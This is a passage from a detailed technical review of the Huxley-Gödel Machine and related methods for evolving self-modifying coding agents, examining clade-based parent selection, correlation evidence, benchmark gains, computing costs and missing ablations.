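The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports the other problem but does not correct it. Agents tend to finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so a new variant's first recorded results come disproportionately from easy tasks. Many variants passed all their first ten recorded tests, but their scores then dropped quickly. The bias was barely visible after more than 50 tests, but in a search with 800 evaluations the average variant takes only about 14, so many never get that far.

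The cautious final choice offers little protection against lucky early results. A variant that passed ten out of ten tests has a first percentile of 66%, higher than the 57% of the variant that passed 30 of 40. The testing policy helps more, because it is likely to choose such a high-scoring variant for further tests, which bring its score down to a realistic level. Until then, the lucky results also count toward its clade and those of all its ancestors, so the HGM may expand it or one of them too early. If the budget runs out before the further tests, the variant could even become the final agent.

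### Where the estimate can mislead

The estimate is an average, but CMP depends on the best member of the clade. If B's children had passed 5 and 10 tests instead of 7 and 8, B's clade would still have 19 passes out of 30, although its best member would look far more promising. Wang and colleagues address this with a testing policy that gives strong variants more tests, and therefore more weight in the pooled rate. This moves the rate toward what the paper calls a soft maximum. With the original scores, if B's second child takes 20 more tests and passes 16, the clade's rate rises from 63% to 70%, closer to the child's 80%.

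This effect is limited because no variant takes the same task twice, so on a set of 60 tasks the second child can contribute at most 60 results. If it passed 48 of them and B's other results stayed the same, the clade's pass rate would be 74%. The weighting also makes the estimate depend on which variants happened to be tested most. If A took 20 more tests and passed 12, its clade's pass rate would rise from 37% to 46%, although those tests would provide no new information about A's descendants.

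The HGM estimates the potential of a variant without children only from the variant's own score. Before their children existed, A had passed 6 of 10 tests and B 4 of 10, so the HGM would have chosen A about 80% of the time, much as a search based on scores would. The HGM can recognize a promising line only once that line has begun to produce good results. The design's only provision for this problem is its random draws, which occasionally let a weak variant produce its first child. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* points out that for a variant with no test results, the draw does not depend on its code change. A repaired editing tool and a pointless rewrite therefore start with equal prospects, although someone reading the code might well tell them apart.

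Bad children can also lower the estimate for a good parent. A itself passed 60% of its tests, but its estimate is only 37%. With perfect final scoring, A's true CMP would be at least as high as A's own success rate. The lower estimate is partly justified, since two bad children are some evidence that A edits code badly. But two children are a small sample, and the edits may have been unlucky.

The testing policy again reduces the effect, because the HGM would normally run fewer than ten tests on each of A's weak children while better variants were available. If it had stopped after three tests on each, and one of those six tests had passed, A's clade would have passed 7 of 16 tests, or 44%.

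Parents and children also share results. Of the 19 passes in B's clade, 15 belong to B's children, yet the HGM draws a separate value for each of the three variants as if their evidence were independent. One lucky run of tests in a deep descendant raises the estimated potential of every ancestor. Wang and colleagues do not correct for this.

For the initial agent, however, pooling helps the search. Its clade contains every test in the tree, so its distribution is narrow and centred on the overall average. In the example, that average is 47% and the initial agent almost never has the highest draw, so the HGM is unlikely to waste steps on it, whereas a rule based on exact CMP might.

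Lai and colleagues also object that the HGM gives distant descendants the same weight as close ones. After several generations of edits, a variant's score may have little to do with the original ancestor. Their method, Clade-AHD, multiplies the weight of each result by 0.8 for every generation between ancestor and descendant, so a descendant five generations down counts about a third as much as the ancestor. The discount has little effect in a tree as shallow as the example, where A's mean would rise from 37.5% to 39% and B's would fall from 62.5% to 61%.

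Removing the discount made Clade-AHD's tours 5.0% longer on the 50-city problems but its knapsack results only 0.1% worse. However, the printed algorithm adds each result to the counts of every ancestor and then sums those counts again over the clade, so it would count a distant descendant's results several times instead of giving them less weight. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, they did not test the discount that the paper describes.

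### Comparison with tree search and bandits

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, also grows a tree and passes results up to the ancestors. Each round has four steps. The search moves down the tree from the root to a promising position, adds a new position below it, estimates the new position's value, often by playing the game out to the end, and updates the statistics of every position along the path. The usual rule for moving down, UCT, picks the child with the highest value of

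Q + C × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

where Q is the child's average result, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how strongly the search favours less-visited options. A and B each have 30 results in their clades, so their bonuses are equal and UCT would pick B whatever the value of C. It would then pick B's second child for the same reason. Thompson sampling spreads its choices, even when the counts are equal.

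Lai and colleagues argue that UCT suits simulations that take little compute, not evaluations that take a lot. UCT's bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average may lie from the true mean. With three visits, a 95% bound of this type extends 78 percentage points on each side of the average, so it barely narrows down a rate between 0 and 100%. With 14 tests, the average number in the HGM, it would still extend 36 points on each side.

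Clade-AHD also criticizes UCT because it cannot distinguish a steady line with results of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from an erratic one with 0, 1 and 0.2, although the erratic one may have more potential. That is true, but Clade-AHD's own Beta distributions cannot distinguish them either. Clade-AHD counts a result of 0.4 as 0.4 of a pass and 0.6 of a failure, so both lines end up with 1.2 passes and 1.8 failures. The HGM has the same problem with whole clades, as B's children showed, because it reduces every clade to two totals.

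The deeper difference from game search is what a result measures. Playing a game to the end samples what a position can lead to, but a benchmark test of a coding agent measures only what that agent can do now. The HGM has to create and test real descendants to learn about a variant's future, so its early estimates reflect little of the variant's long-term potential.

UCT and Clade-AHD also differ from the HGM in that they start at the root and compare only siblings at each level, so a child never competes with its own parent. The HGM compares all variants in a single draw, which gives it more freedom but also means that variants with overlapping evidence compete with one another.

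The rule for adding variants comes from research on bandit problems. In the standard problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates and must divide a limited number of plays between trying them out and playing the best one. In an infinite-armed bandit there are too many arms to try, so the gambler must also decide when to try a new one. For the HGM, a variant is an arm, a test is a play, and an expansion adds an arm. The HGM's condition for expansion, N^α ≥ |T|, comes from UCB-AIR, an algorithm that Yizao Wang, Jean-Yves Audibert and Rémi Munos published in 2008.

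Thompson sampling comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to win as much as possible over all plays, but only the final agent matters for the HGM. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to Monte Carlo tree search, whose usual rules aim at cumulative reward, but it also applies to Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling tends to keep testing the current leader, even when testing a close rival might reveal more about which is better. Some bandit methods are designed to identify the best arm with a fixed budget, but they assume all the arms are known from the start.

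Infinite-armed bandit models also usually assume that each new arm is drawn independently from the same pool. In the HGM, each parent is in effect a separate pool, and the HGM uses clade counts to estimate which pool is best. This helps only if parents differ in the quality of their descendants and a few early descendants are enough to reveal the difference.

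## Evidence on whether current scores predict good descendants

Wang and colleagues claim that an agent's current score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, which they call the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. If they are right, this mismatch is the main practical reason to prefer the HGM to a search guided by scores.

A variant's current score could predict how high its descendants score or how much they improve on it. For a search that returns only one final agent, the descendants' scores matter, but some of the evidence measures improvement instead, and a variant can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

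### Correlations in the Huxley-Gödel Machine study

Wang and colleagues analyzed the three trees that SICA, the DGM and the HGM had produced by the end of their searches. They defined a variant's empirical CMP as the highest pass rate among its descendants, excluding the variant itself, and correlated it with the signal each method uses to choose parents. For SICA and the DGM, that signal was the variant's own score, without the DGM's bonus for having few children. For the HGM, it was the pooled pass rate of the variant's clade.

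The pooled rate would include the best descendant's own tests, so it would partly overlap with the result it is used to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the variant's own tests and all tests from the branch that contains the best descendant. In the earlier seven-variant example, the initial agent's best descendant is B's second child, which passed 8 of 10 tests. The corrected estimate for the initial agent excludes its own tests and B's whole branch, leaving only A's branch, with 11 passes in 30. For B, only the first child's 7 passes in 10 remain. The correlation then measures whether a variant's other branches predict how well its best descendant did.

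| Signal | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM: own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM: rest of the clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures weight each variant by the number of tests behind its signal. SICA runs every variant on the same number of tasks, so its weighted and unweighted figures are the same.

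A variant's own score correlates positively with its best descendant's score in every column, but it accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variance. HGM's signal correlates more strongly in every column. On SWE-bench, though, its unweighted lead over SICA is small (0.512 against 0.444), and most of the gap in the weighted figures comes from the weighting, which favours variants with large clades near the root of the tree.

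The samples are also small. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 evaluations, or about six variants at 60 evaluations each. The last variant had no descendants, which leaves about five points. With so few, a correlation of 0.444 is compatible with a true correlation that is strongly positive or strongly negative. For the HGM, the corrected estimate exists only for variants with at least two tested branches, and a tree of 55 variants can have at most 27 of those. Even with 27 independent points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.512 would run from about 0.16 to 0.75. The points are also not independent, because every ancestor of the best agent has that agent as its target.

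A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues calculated each signal only on the tree its own method grew. The three searches favoured different variants and gave them different numbers of descendants and tests. Wang and colleagues do not report the natural control, which is to correlate variants' own scores with empirical CMP on the HGM's tree, where both signals could predict the same outcomes.

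Clade size can also produce a correlation by itself. If every variant truly solved 50% of the tasks and had taken ten tests, the best of two descendants would score 59% on average and the best of twenty 79%. The HGM expands variants whose clades score well, so those clades grow larger and their maxima rise, even if the variants had no special potential. The bias toward easy tasks in a variant's first recorded results makes this worse, because a new descendant with an inflated early score can set the maximum for all its ancestors.

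Finally, the HGM's use of descendants limits what the comparison can show. Wang and colleagues took the signal from the finished tree, so it may include branches that appeared after the best descendant. The test also leaves out variants without children, which must be evaluated in the HGM by their own scores and will often be the most likely next parents.

### What children inherit

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs of the DGM's runs, examining children's scores separately from their change relative to the parent. In the main SWE-bench run, if one parent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored 6.5 points higher on average (a regression slope of 0.65). But the change from parent to child did not grow with the parent's quality (slope −0.15, confidence interval −0.35 to +0.02). The analysis measured quality on one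 half of the tasks and change on the other, so that luck in the parent's score could not create a trend. Better agents seem to have passed on most of their lead without making better edits.

A typical edit repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average change was +1.1 points, but the edits varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. After allowing for noise in the tests, He estimates the real standard deviation at about 6.4 points.

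With a spread that large, weaker variants will often have better descendants by luck. Suppose one variant truly solves 50% of the tasks and another 45%, and neither has any hidden potential. Children inherit their parent's full level, and each edit adds a random change with mean zero and standard deviation 6.4 points. If each variant has one child, the weaker parent's child will be better about 29% of the time. After four successive edits to each line, the weaker line will be ahead about 39% of the time.

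A simulation of the whole DGM search by He supports a similar conclusion. The simulated edits had no effect on average but had the measured spread, and the best simulated agent reached a median of 51%, close to the real DGM's 50%. Since the inputs came from the same run, this shows only that selection among random edits would have been enough to reach that score. Even so, it makes the two dips in the DGM's best lineage poor evidence that those weaker ancestors had unusual potential.

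Inheritance also suggests a simpler explanation for the HGM's correlations. If children inherit most of their parent's skill level, a variant's branches will resemble one another, and pooling their results will measure that level better than the variant's own few tests. The clade estimate could therefore predict the best descendant well without detecting anything beyond current skill. Ruling this out would require showing that the estimate still improves predictions after accounting for a well-measured score of the variant itself.

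Noise is probably only part of the explanation, though. If it were the full explanation, giving more weight to better-tested variants should raise the DGM's correlation. This raises it slightly on Polyglot but lowers it from 0.406 to 0.285 on SWE-bench.

### A controlled test with a shared editor

The logs of a finished search cannot show what would have happened if it had expanded other variants. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, reports an experiment that comes closer to answering this. It used the final agents of four methods for evolving scaffolds (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA), all with GPT-5.4 as the backbone. The tasks came from τ³-Banking, which has 97 customer-service tasks at a bank, and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 command-line tasks. On each benchmark, the experiment used two scaffolds, MiniSWE and Codex. The methods could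 edit MiniSWE's source code, but in Codex they could change only outer layers such as prompts, skills and configuration.

Each combination of benchmark and scaffold had one pool of four parents. Every parent produced three children, 48 in all, through the same analysis and editing steps from A-Evolve. The three children of a parent shared the logs of one run on 50 training tasks. The group then ran every parent and child eight times on test tasks not used in the editing, 27 for banking and 20 for the command line. A parent's gain was the average test score of its three children minus its own test score.

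The parent with the highest test score did not have the largest gain in any of the four pools. The group also checked how often three existing selection rules, using only training or validation results, would have picked the parent with the largest gain. The rules were HyperAgents' score-weighted draw (similar to the DGM's), A-Evolve's choice of the highest validation score, and GEPA's sampling from the agents that do best on individual tasks.

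| Pool | Average chance of picking the best parent | Random choice | Gain of the best parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 17.5% | 25% | −2.0 points |
| Banking, Codex | 8.8% | 25% | +19.6 points |
| Command line, MiniSWE | 59.5% | 25% | +4.0 points |
| Command line, Codex | 55.7% | 25% | +1.5 points |

The rules did worse than chance on banking and about twice as well as chance on coding. In the first pool, even the best parent produced children worse than itself.

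This design is much cleaner than a correlation across finished trees, because every parent got the same number of children and the same editor, but it has only four pools. If current scores had nothing to do with gains, the top scorer would still miss the largest gain in all four pools about 32% of the time. The contrast between banking and coding may also depend on very few events. A-Evolve's rule picks one parent per pool, so barring ties each pick is either right or wrong. The averages are hard to explain unless the rule was right in both coding pools and wrong in both banking pools. That would be two correct picks out of four, not far from the one expected by chance.

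Measuring gain also puts high-scoring parents at a disadvantage. Suppose that four parents and all their children have a true solve rate of 70%, but the parents happen to score 73%, 71%, 69% and 67% on the test. If their children average 70%, the gains are −3, −1, +1 and +3 points. The highest scorer has the lowest gain because the calculation subtracts the parent's whole score, including the part due to luck. This is an example of regression to the mean. *Beneath the Surface* reports variation between runs on the full benchmarks that implies an error of roughly 2.5 points in each parent's test score, which is larger than the best gain in one of the coding pools.

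High-scoring agents also have fewer failures to repair and more successes to break. An edit that repairs a fifth of an agent's failures and breaks a fifth of its successes lifts a 30% agent to 38% and drops a 70% agent to 62%. Anyone looking for the best final agent would still want the stronger agent's child. This handicap also affects the selection rules' hit rates, even though the rules did not use the test scores and so luck in those scores could not have influenced their choices.

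The Codex banking pool provides the strongest evidence. Judging by the changes reported for the test tasks, its four parents scored within about seven points of one another, so a gain of 19.6 points would have put the children well above every parent in the pool. In the coding pools, however, the best gains were smaller than the differences between the parents' scores, so the parent with the largest gain may not have had the best children.

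The experiment also leaves out part of what the HGM is meant to find. A shared editor made all the changes, so the experiment could not show whether a parent was unusually good at rewriting itself. Three children from one generation also provide little evidence about a lineage whose gains appear after several rounds. The experiment measures how easily an outside editor could improve each agent's scaffold, which is only one part of metaproductivity.

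### Parents and descendants in a search for training algorithms

The third body of evidence covers longer lines of descent, but the variants are training algorithms instead of agents. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system in which language-model agents devise new versions of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. POISE tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO, by using each to train a small mathematics model and scoring the model on six benchmarks. The overall score rose from 47.8 for GRPO to 52.5 for the best new algorithm.

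POISE chose three parents in each round. Xia and colleagues looked back at 21 comparable rounds and asked which parent eventually had the strongest descendant. In 11 rounds it was not the one with the highest score at the time. Across 50 pairs of parents from the same round, 26 had their order reversed between current score and best descendant. In one round the ranking turned over completely:

| Parent | Score when selected | Best descendant |
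|---|---|---|
| ZA-GRPO | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Anchor-GRPO | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| BN-GRPO | 44.2 | 52.5 |

Of the 33 selections in which the parent scored below the original GRPO, 27 later led to a descendant that beat it.

A reversal rate of 26 in 50 is about what chance would produce. The count by rounds is slightly more favorable to current scores. If scores had no predictive value, the top scorer of three would have the best descendant in about 7 of 21 rounds, and it did in 10. A result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the results are compatible with scores that predict descendants weakly or not at all.

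These figures cover only the parents that POISE selected, and it considered diversity, strength on individual benchmarks and an estimate of future descendants' gains as well as score. A low scorer was therefore selected only if it looked good in some other way, which weakens the link between score and later success within this group. The link could be stronger among all 64 algorithms, some of which were clearly hopeless (the worst scored 14.1).

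The scores are also noisy. One more solved problem on either of the two 30-problem AIME tests moves the overall score by about 0.7 points. The parents in a round also had different numbers of descendants, so the problem that larger clades tend to have higher maxima applies here too. Xia and colleagues call the record "retrospective rather than controlled causal evidence".

A child also depends less on its parent in POISE than in the DGM. When the system proposes a child, it sees algorithms from other branches and ideas from the literature, so a good child may take little from its parent. BN-GRPO, for example, scaled the learning signal across a whole batch of problems, which made training more stable but weakened the signal from rare successes on hard ones. Its child AV-GRPO replaced that scaling with a different one and scored 50.9, and a further correction produced the best algorithm of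 the search. BN-GRPO was useful partly because its failure exposed a specific flaw that the next edit could fix. A current score cannot show whether a variant is weak because of one repairable mistake or for many reasons.

### How far the mismatch holds

Experiments that change the selection rule give indirect evidence, and most of it suggests that scores are useful but should not be the only basis for choosing which program to edit. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) compares three rules in a search for programs that pack circles into a space. Sampling parents by score and number of offspring worked best, always editing the best program came second, and always editing the original program did worst. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four rules on question answering and instruction following, and the greedy rule, which always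 edits the current best program, came last on both. But each rule had only one run, and changing one setting of the best rule from 1.5 to 2 moved its question-answering score by 12 points, so the greedy rule's deficits of about five and four points against that best rule are weak evidence. A greedy search can also fail because it lacks variety, even if scores predict descendants fairly well.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* comes closest to testing the HGM's signal against the parent's score inside a search. In its calibration runs, better parents again had better children. In twelve runs for each of four combinations of model and benchmark, choosing parents by the HGM's method gave a final agent 0.9 to 3.6 points better on average than choosing them by their own score. But the HGM's method created 144 or 176 children per run, while the alternative created only 24. The alternative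 had used most of its evaluations to fit a formula that, with a single positive slope, could not change the ranking of the parents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which signal is better.

It is reasonably well established that coding agents' current scores leave most of the variation in later success unexplained. The scores are still quite useful, since He found that children inherit about two thirds of a difference between parents, and the existing rules did well in both coding pools. The stronger claim, that some coding agents have a lasting potential that can be seen in their clades but not in their scores, remains unproven. The HGM's correlations fit that claim, but they also fit a search in which children inherit their parent's level, the effects of edits are mostly luck, and pooling results across a clade only measures that level better.

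Outside coding, the signs of a mismatch between current scores and the quality of descendants are stronger, but they rest on less evidence. On banking tasks, selection rules based on scores did worse than chance, but in only two pools. In the search for training algorithms, the ranking of the selected parents by score predicted almost nothing about their descendants, but looking only at selected parents may have hidden a real relationship. If only coding skill helps an agent edit its own code, that could explain a difference between the domains. Neither study tests this, because in both something other than the parent made the edits.

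## Performance of agents found by the Huxley-Gödel Machine

The HGM could still find better agents than its predecessors did, even if its estimate of potential mostly measures current skill. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the HGM, the DGM and SICA from the same starting agent, a simple loop with a shell and a file editor. They ran two experiments, one on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and one on Polyglot, allowing each search 800 evaluations.

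In both experiments, the agents used a strong model to edit their own code and a cheaper, weaker one to solve benchmark tasks. These were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench, and two open Qwen3-Coder models with 480 billion and 30 billion parameters on Polyglot. Using two models saves money but weakens the link between solving tasks and self-editing, because a variant's scaffold works with a different model for each.

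| | SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved of 60 | CPU-hours | Polyglot, tasks solved of 59 | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 (40.0%) | | 12 (20.3%) | |
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | did not finish | 15 (25.4%) | 572 |
| DGM | 32 (53.3%) | 1,231 | 16 (27.1%) | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 (56.7%) | 517 | 18 (30.5%) | 347 |

The paper gives only percentages. The Polyglot figures match whole numbers of tasks if the set had 59.

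### How large the lead is

The HGM came first on both benchmarks, but it beat the DGM by only two tasks on each. An agent's score can easily change that much between runs. *Beneath the Surface*, the study with the shared editor, ran 20 agents eight times each on benchmarks of 89 and 97 tasks. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent ranged from 1.7 to 4.8 points. The HGM's lead on SWE-bench was 3.3 points on 60 tasks, and scores normally vary more when there are fewer tasks.

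Whole searches also vary from run to run, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, the final scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The HGM led the DGM on Polyglot by 3.4 points, or about one standard deviation. The HGM finished first twice, which adds a little evidence, but it would do so one time in nine if all three methods were equally good.

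SICA's 50.0% on SWE-bench is especially hard to interpret because errors stopped the run after 360 evaluations, 45% of the budget, and the score it would have reached with the full budget is unknown. The errors occurred because requests exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in at once. The requests may have grown so long because SICA gives the editing agent access to the entire history of the search.

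The three methods ranked in the order that Wang and colleagues predicted. The results are compatible with the HGM being a better search method, but also with no difference in the quality of the final agents.

### Computing time

The HGM used less than half of the DGM's CPU-hours on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot, and these savings are far too large to be luck. The figures are for allocated hours, which presumably include idle time on reserved processors.

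Idle time probably explains most of the Polyglot gap. The DGM used 2,385 CPU-hours for 800 tests there, or about three hours per test, although each agent had a time limit of one hour. If every test had taken the full hour, testing would account for 800 hours. The DGM gives a working child at least ten tests, so it would have created about 80 children at most, adding 80 hours at an hour each. Processors probably spent much of the remaining 1,500 hours waiting for the slowest tests of a new child to finish, which the HGM's asynchronous version avoids.

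An asynchronous DGM might recover much of this time without changing how it chooses parents, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also don't report how much each method spent on language model calls, which can cost far more than processors. Their experiments cost about $5,000 in total, compared with about $22,000 for the original DGM run on SWE-bench, but they used different and much cheaper backbone models.

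### The longer run and unfamiliar tasks

In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the HGM 8,000 evaluations and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They removed the file editor from the starting agent, which left only a shell, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 266 tasks (53.2%), and the best agent the search found solved 307 (61.4%). The best agent scored higher than any human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the public leaderboard and ranked in the top ten among all officially checked entries.

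A gain of 41 tasks is much less likely to be due to chance than a lead of two. Some of the gain probably comes from selecting an agent that scored well by luck, since the search used the same 500 tasks. Neither the DGM nor SICA was run at this scale, so the result shows that the HGM can improve an agent, but not that it does so better than a simpler search.

The researchers tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite to check whether the improvement extended to other tasks. Lite shares 93 of its 300 tasks with SWE-bench Verified, so they reported separate scores for the full set and for the other 207 tasks. They compared the agent with SWE-agent, a coding agent designed by humans. The table gives their percentages as numbers of tasks and includes the GPT-5 results from both the October 2025 and ICLR 2026 versions of the paper.

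| Agent and backbone model | All 300 tasks | 207 tasks not in Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 132 (44.0%) | 72 (34.8%) |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 143 (47.6%) | 82 (39.6%) |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 147 (49.0%) | 83 (40.1%) |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 170 (56.7%) | 100 (48.3%) |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 (October 2025) | 171 (57%) | 99 (47.8%) |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 (ICLR version) | 172 (57.3%) | 101 (48.8%) |

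With GPT-5 mini, the HGM's agent solved 11 more of the 207 new tasks than the starting agent, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Subtracting one column from the other gives a gain of only four tasks, or 4.3 points, on the 93 tasks that the search had used. If the agent had only adapted to particular tasks, its gain should have been larger on the ones used in the search. This result is better evidence of general improvement than anything in the 60-task comparison.

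The evidence is still modest. In the DGM logs that He analysed, a single edit typically changed the outcome on about 13 of 58 tasks, some for better and some for worse. At the same rate, about 46 of the 207 results would change. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a net gain of 11 would be about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Both sets of tasks also come from SWE-bench's small group of Python projects, so the new tasks are not very different from the old ones.

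The ICLR version adds a test on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent tasks that models are less likely to have memorized. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the agent solved 27.0% of the Lite version, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. Wang and colleagues do not give the starting agent's score, so the result shows that the final agent was competitive, but not how much the search contributed.

### What "human-level" means

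In the paper's title, "human-level coding agent development" refers to a comparison with agents that people have designed, not with human programmers. In the October 2025 version, the phrase rests on Lite scores of 57% for the HGM's agent and 56.7% for SWE-agent, then the best officially checked entry on the leaderboard. The HGM's agent solved one more of the 300 Lite tasks than SWE-agent, but one fewer of the 207 that are not in Verified. In the ICLR version, it leads by two tasks on all 300 and by one on the 207.

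"Matching" is a fair word for these results, but the two agents used different models, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so a tie between them does not show that their scaffolds are equally good. The comparison in which both agents used GPT-5 mini is more informative. The HGM's agent led by four tasks on the full set and by one on the new tasks, though SWE-agent may have been at a disadvantage because it ran with the configuration from its Claude 4 Sonnet entry, while the HGM had developed its agent with GPT-5 mini. It is still a real achievement that a search that started with little more than a shell produced something close to a leading human design.

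The evidence that the improvement transfers to GPT-5 is weaker. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 raised the agent's score from 147 tasks to 172. The starting agent never ran with GPT-5, so the larger model might account for the whole rise, and the scaffold the search found might be no better with GPT-5 than the original.

Coding agents have become much better since then. In the company-published scores that R&D World (2026) collected up to June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 95.0% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Both scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a newer model, which the company calls its most capable for technical work.

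Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a best score of 29.1% in July on a benchmark that also includes code design in the score. The best score for working code alone was 56.8%. The HGM's agents matched the human-designed agents of autumn 2025 on a benchmark family where the strongest models now score close to the maximum.

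### Which change produced the gains

The HGM differs from the DGM in several ways. It chooses parents by the results of their clades, tests agents on one task at a time, creates more variants, runs steps asynchronously, and picks the final agent by a cautious estimate instead of an average. An ablation, which removes one component at a time, could separate the effects of these changes. Wang and colleagues report no ablations, even in the ICLR version, and used the asynchronous procedure in every HGM experiment.

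The most useful ablation would have the HGM choose parents by their own results instead of their clades' results, with everything else unchanged. This would require a small change to the code. The searches cost $5,000 for about 12,000 evaluations, or roughly 40 cents each, so a run of 800 would cost about $300. Several repeats of both versions would probably have cost less than the original experiments.

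Without that test, the HGM's larger number of variants is a serious alternative explanation. With 800 evaluations, the HGM can create about 55 variants and SICA only 13. The DGM falls in between, because it stops testing children that fail the first stage. The model calls that created the HGM's additional variants did not count against its budget.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. He estimated that the true effects of the DGM's edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If every edit were a random draw with that spread, and the search could always identify the best result, the best of 55 edits would beat the best of 13 by about 4 points on average. The HGM cannot reliably identify the best variant from so few tests, so its actual advantage would be smaller. Still, 4 points is more than the HGM's lead over the DGM on either benchmark, and the calculation assumes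 no skill in choosing parents.

The contribution of the clade estimate remains unknown. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* compares parent-selection rules but does not settle the question, because the number of children differed there too. Experiments on two later systems, the Mendel Gödel Machine and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, reran the HGM only as a baseline.

The edits themselves provide few clues. Wang and colleagues found one variant that had learned to refine its work repeatedly, so a single expansion of it contained several rounds of self-modification. Many variants also saved their edits inside their own code as a patch file, which lists added and removed lines. The next patch then included changes to that file, and after a few generations the files contained patches of patches. Wang and colleagues suggest this history could encourage an agent to think further ahead. It could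 equally be clutter, and they did not test whether deleting it made a difference.

### Scaffold evolution and repeated attempts

All three searches use hundreds of attempts on the same tasks, so another natural baseline is to give the unmodified starting agent more attempts at each task. With 800 evaluations and 60 tasks, it could have made 13 attempts at each. The HGM paper does not include this comparison.

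*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared another method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), with alternatives on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini as backbone models. Every method started with the same scaffold, which had only a shell, and could make five attempts per task. AHE used its attempts to revise one scaffold for all the tasks. Another of the methods, harness scaling, revised the scaffold separately for each task.

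In one setting the agents had no access to the official tests, so when they made independent attempts, the model had to pick the best one. In the other setting the tests were available as feedback and to identify a successful attempt. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
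| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE: one evolving scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling: a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared scaffold was the worst way to use five attempts in both settings. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt. With tests, AHE solved many more tasks at least once, but on average its attempts succeeded 69.7% of the time, about two percentage points more than the starting scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of AHE's apparent gain came from having several tries.

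This is a strong criticism of papers that present a high score on the search tasks as proof of a better agent, but a weaker one of searching for scaffolds in general. Repeated attempts produce solutions to particular tasks, and someone fixing a new bug has no official tests to identify the right solution. A better scaffold can help on every later task without extra attempts, so its performance on tasks that the search has not used matters most.

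Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested this, evolving scaffolds on 45 tasks, choosing among them on 10 more and testing the result on the other 34. The average success rate was 63.2% before and after evolution. GPT-5.4's rate did not change, Claude Opus 4.6's rose by 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs, the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few points. The search was also very short, since a budget of five rounds allows only four revisions of the starting scaffold.

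Longer searches have done better. *Beneath the Surface* ran AHE and three other methods for up to 20 generations. On the 20 command-line tasks not used in the search, AHE's gains, calculated from the reported results, were about 8 points with the MiniSWE scaffold and about 3 with Codex. Across all methods and both benchmarks, the success rate on unused tasks rose in 10 of 16 cases. The gains did not always carry over to a different benchmark. All four MiniSWE agents evolved on command-line tasks did slightly worse than the agent they started from on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks.

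*Evo-Bench* (2026) also found that scores with the models Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept rising as the search budget grew from 10 rounds in 24 hours to 20 rounds in 48. It did not compare these results with those from using the same amount of computing on repeated attempts.

Whether a search pays for itself depends on how often people will use the resulting agent. In the banking experiment from *Beneath the Surface*, AHE's agent solved 56.7% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, at a cost of about $3.50 per task. The original agent needed eight attempts to solve 54.6%, at about $6.20 per task. The search cost $1,235, so it would pay for itself after roughly 460 tasks. This estimate assumes that there is a way to recognize a successful attempt and that the advantage holds on new tasks. The figures can't confirm the second assumption because they include the tasks used in the search.

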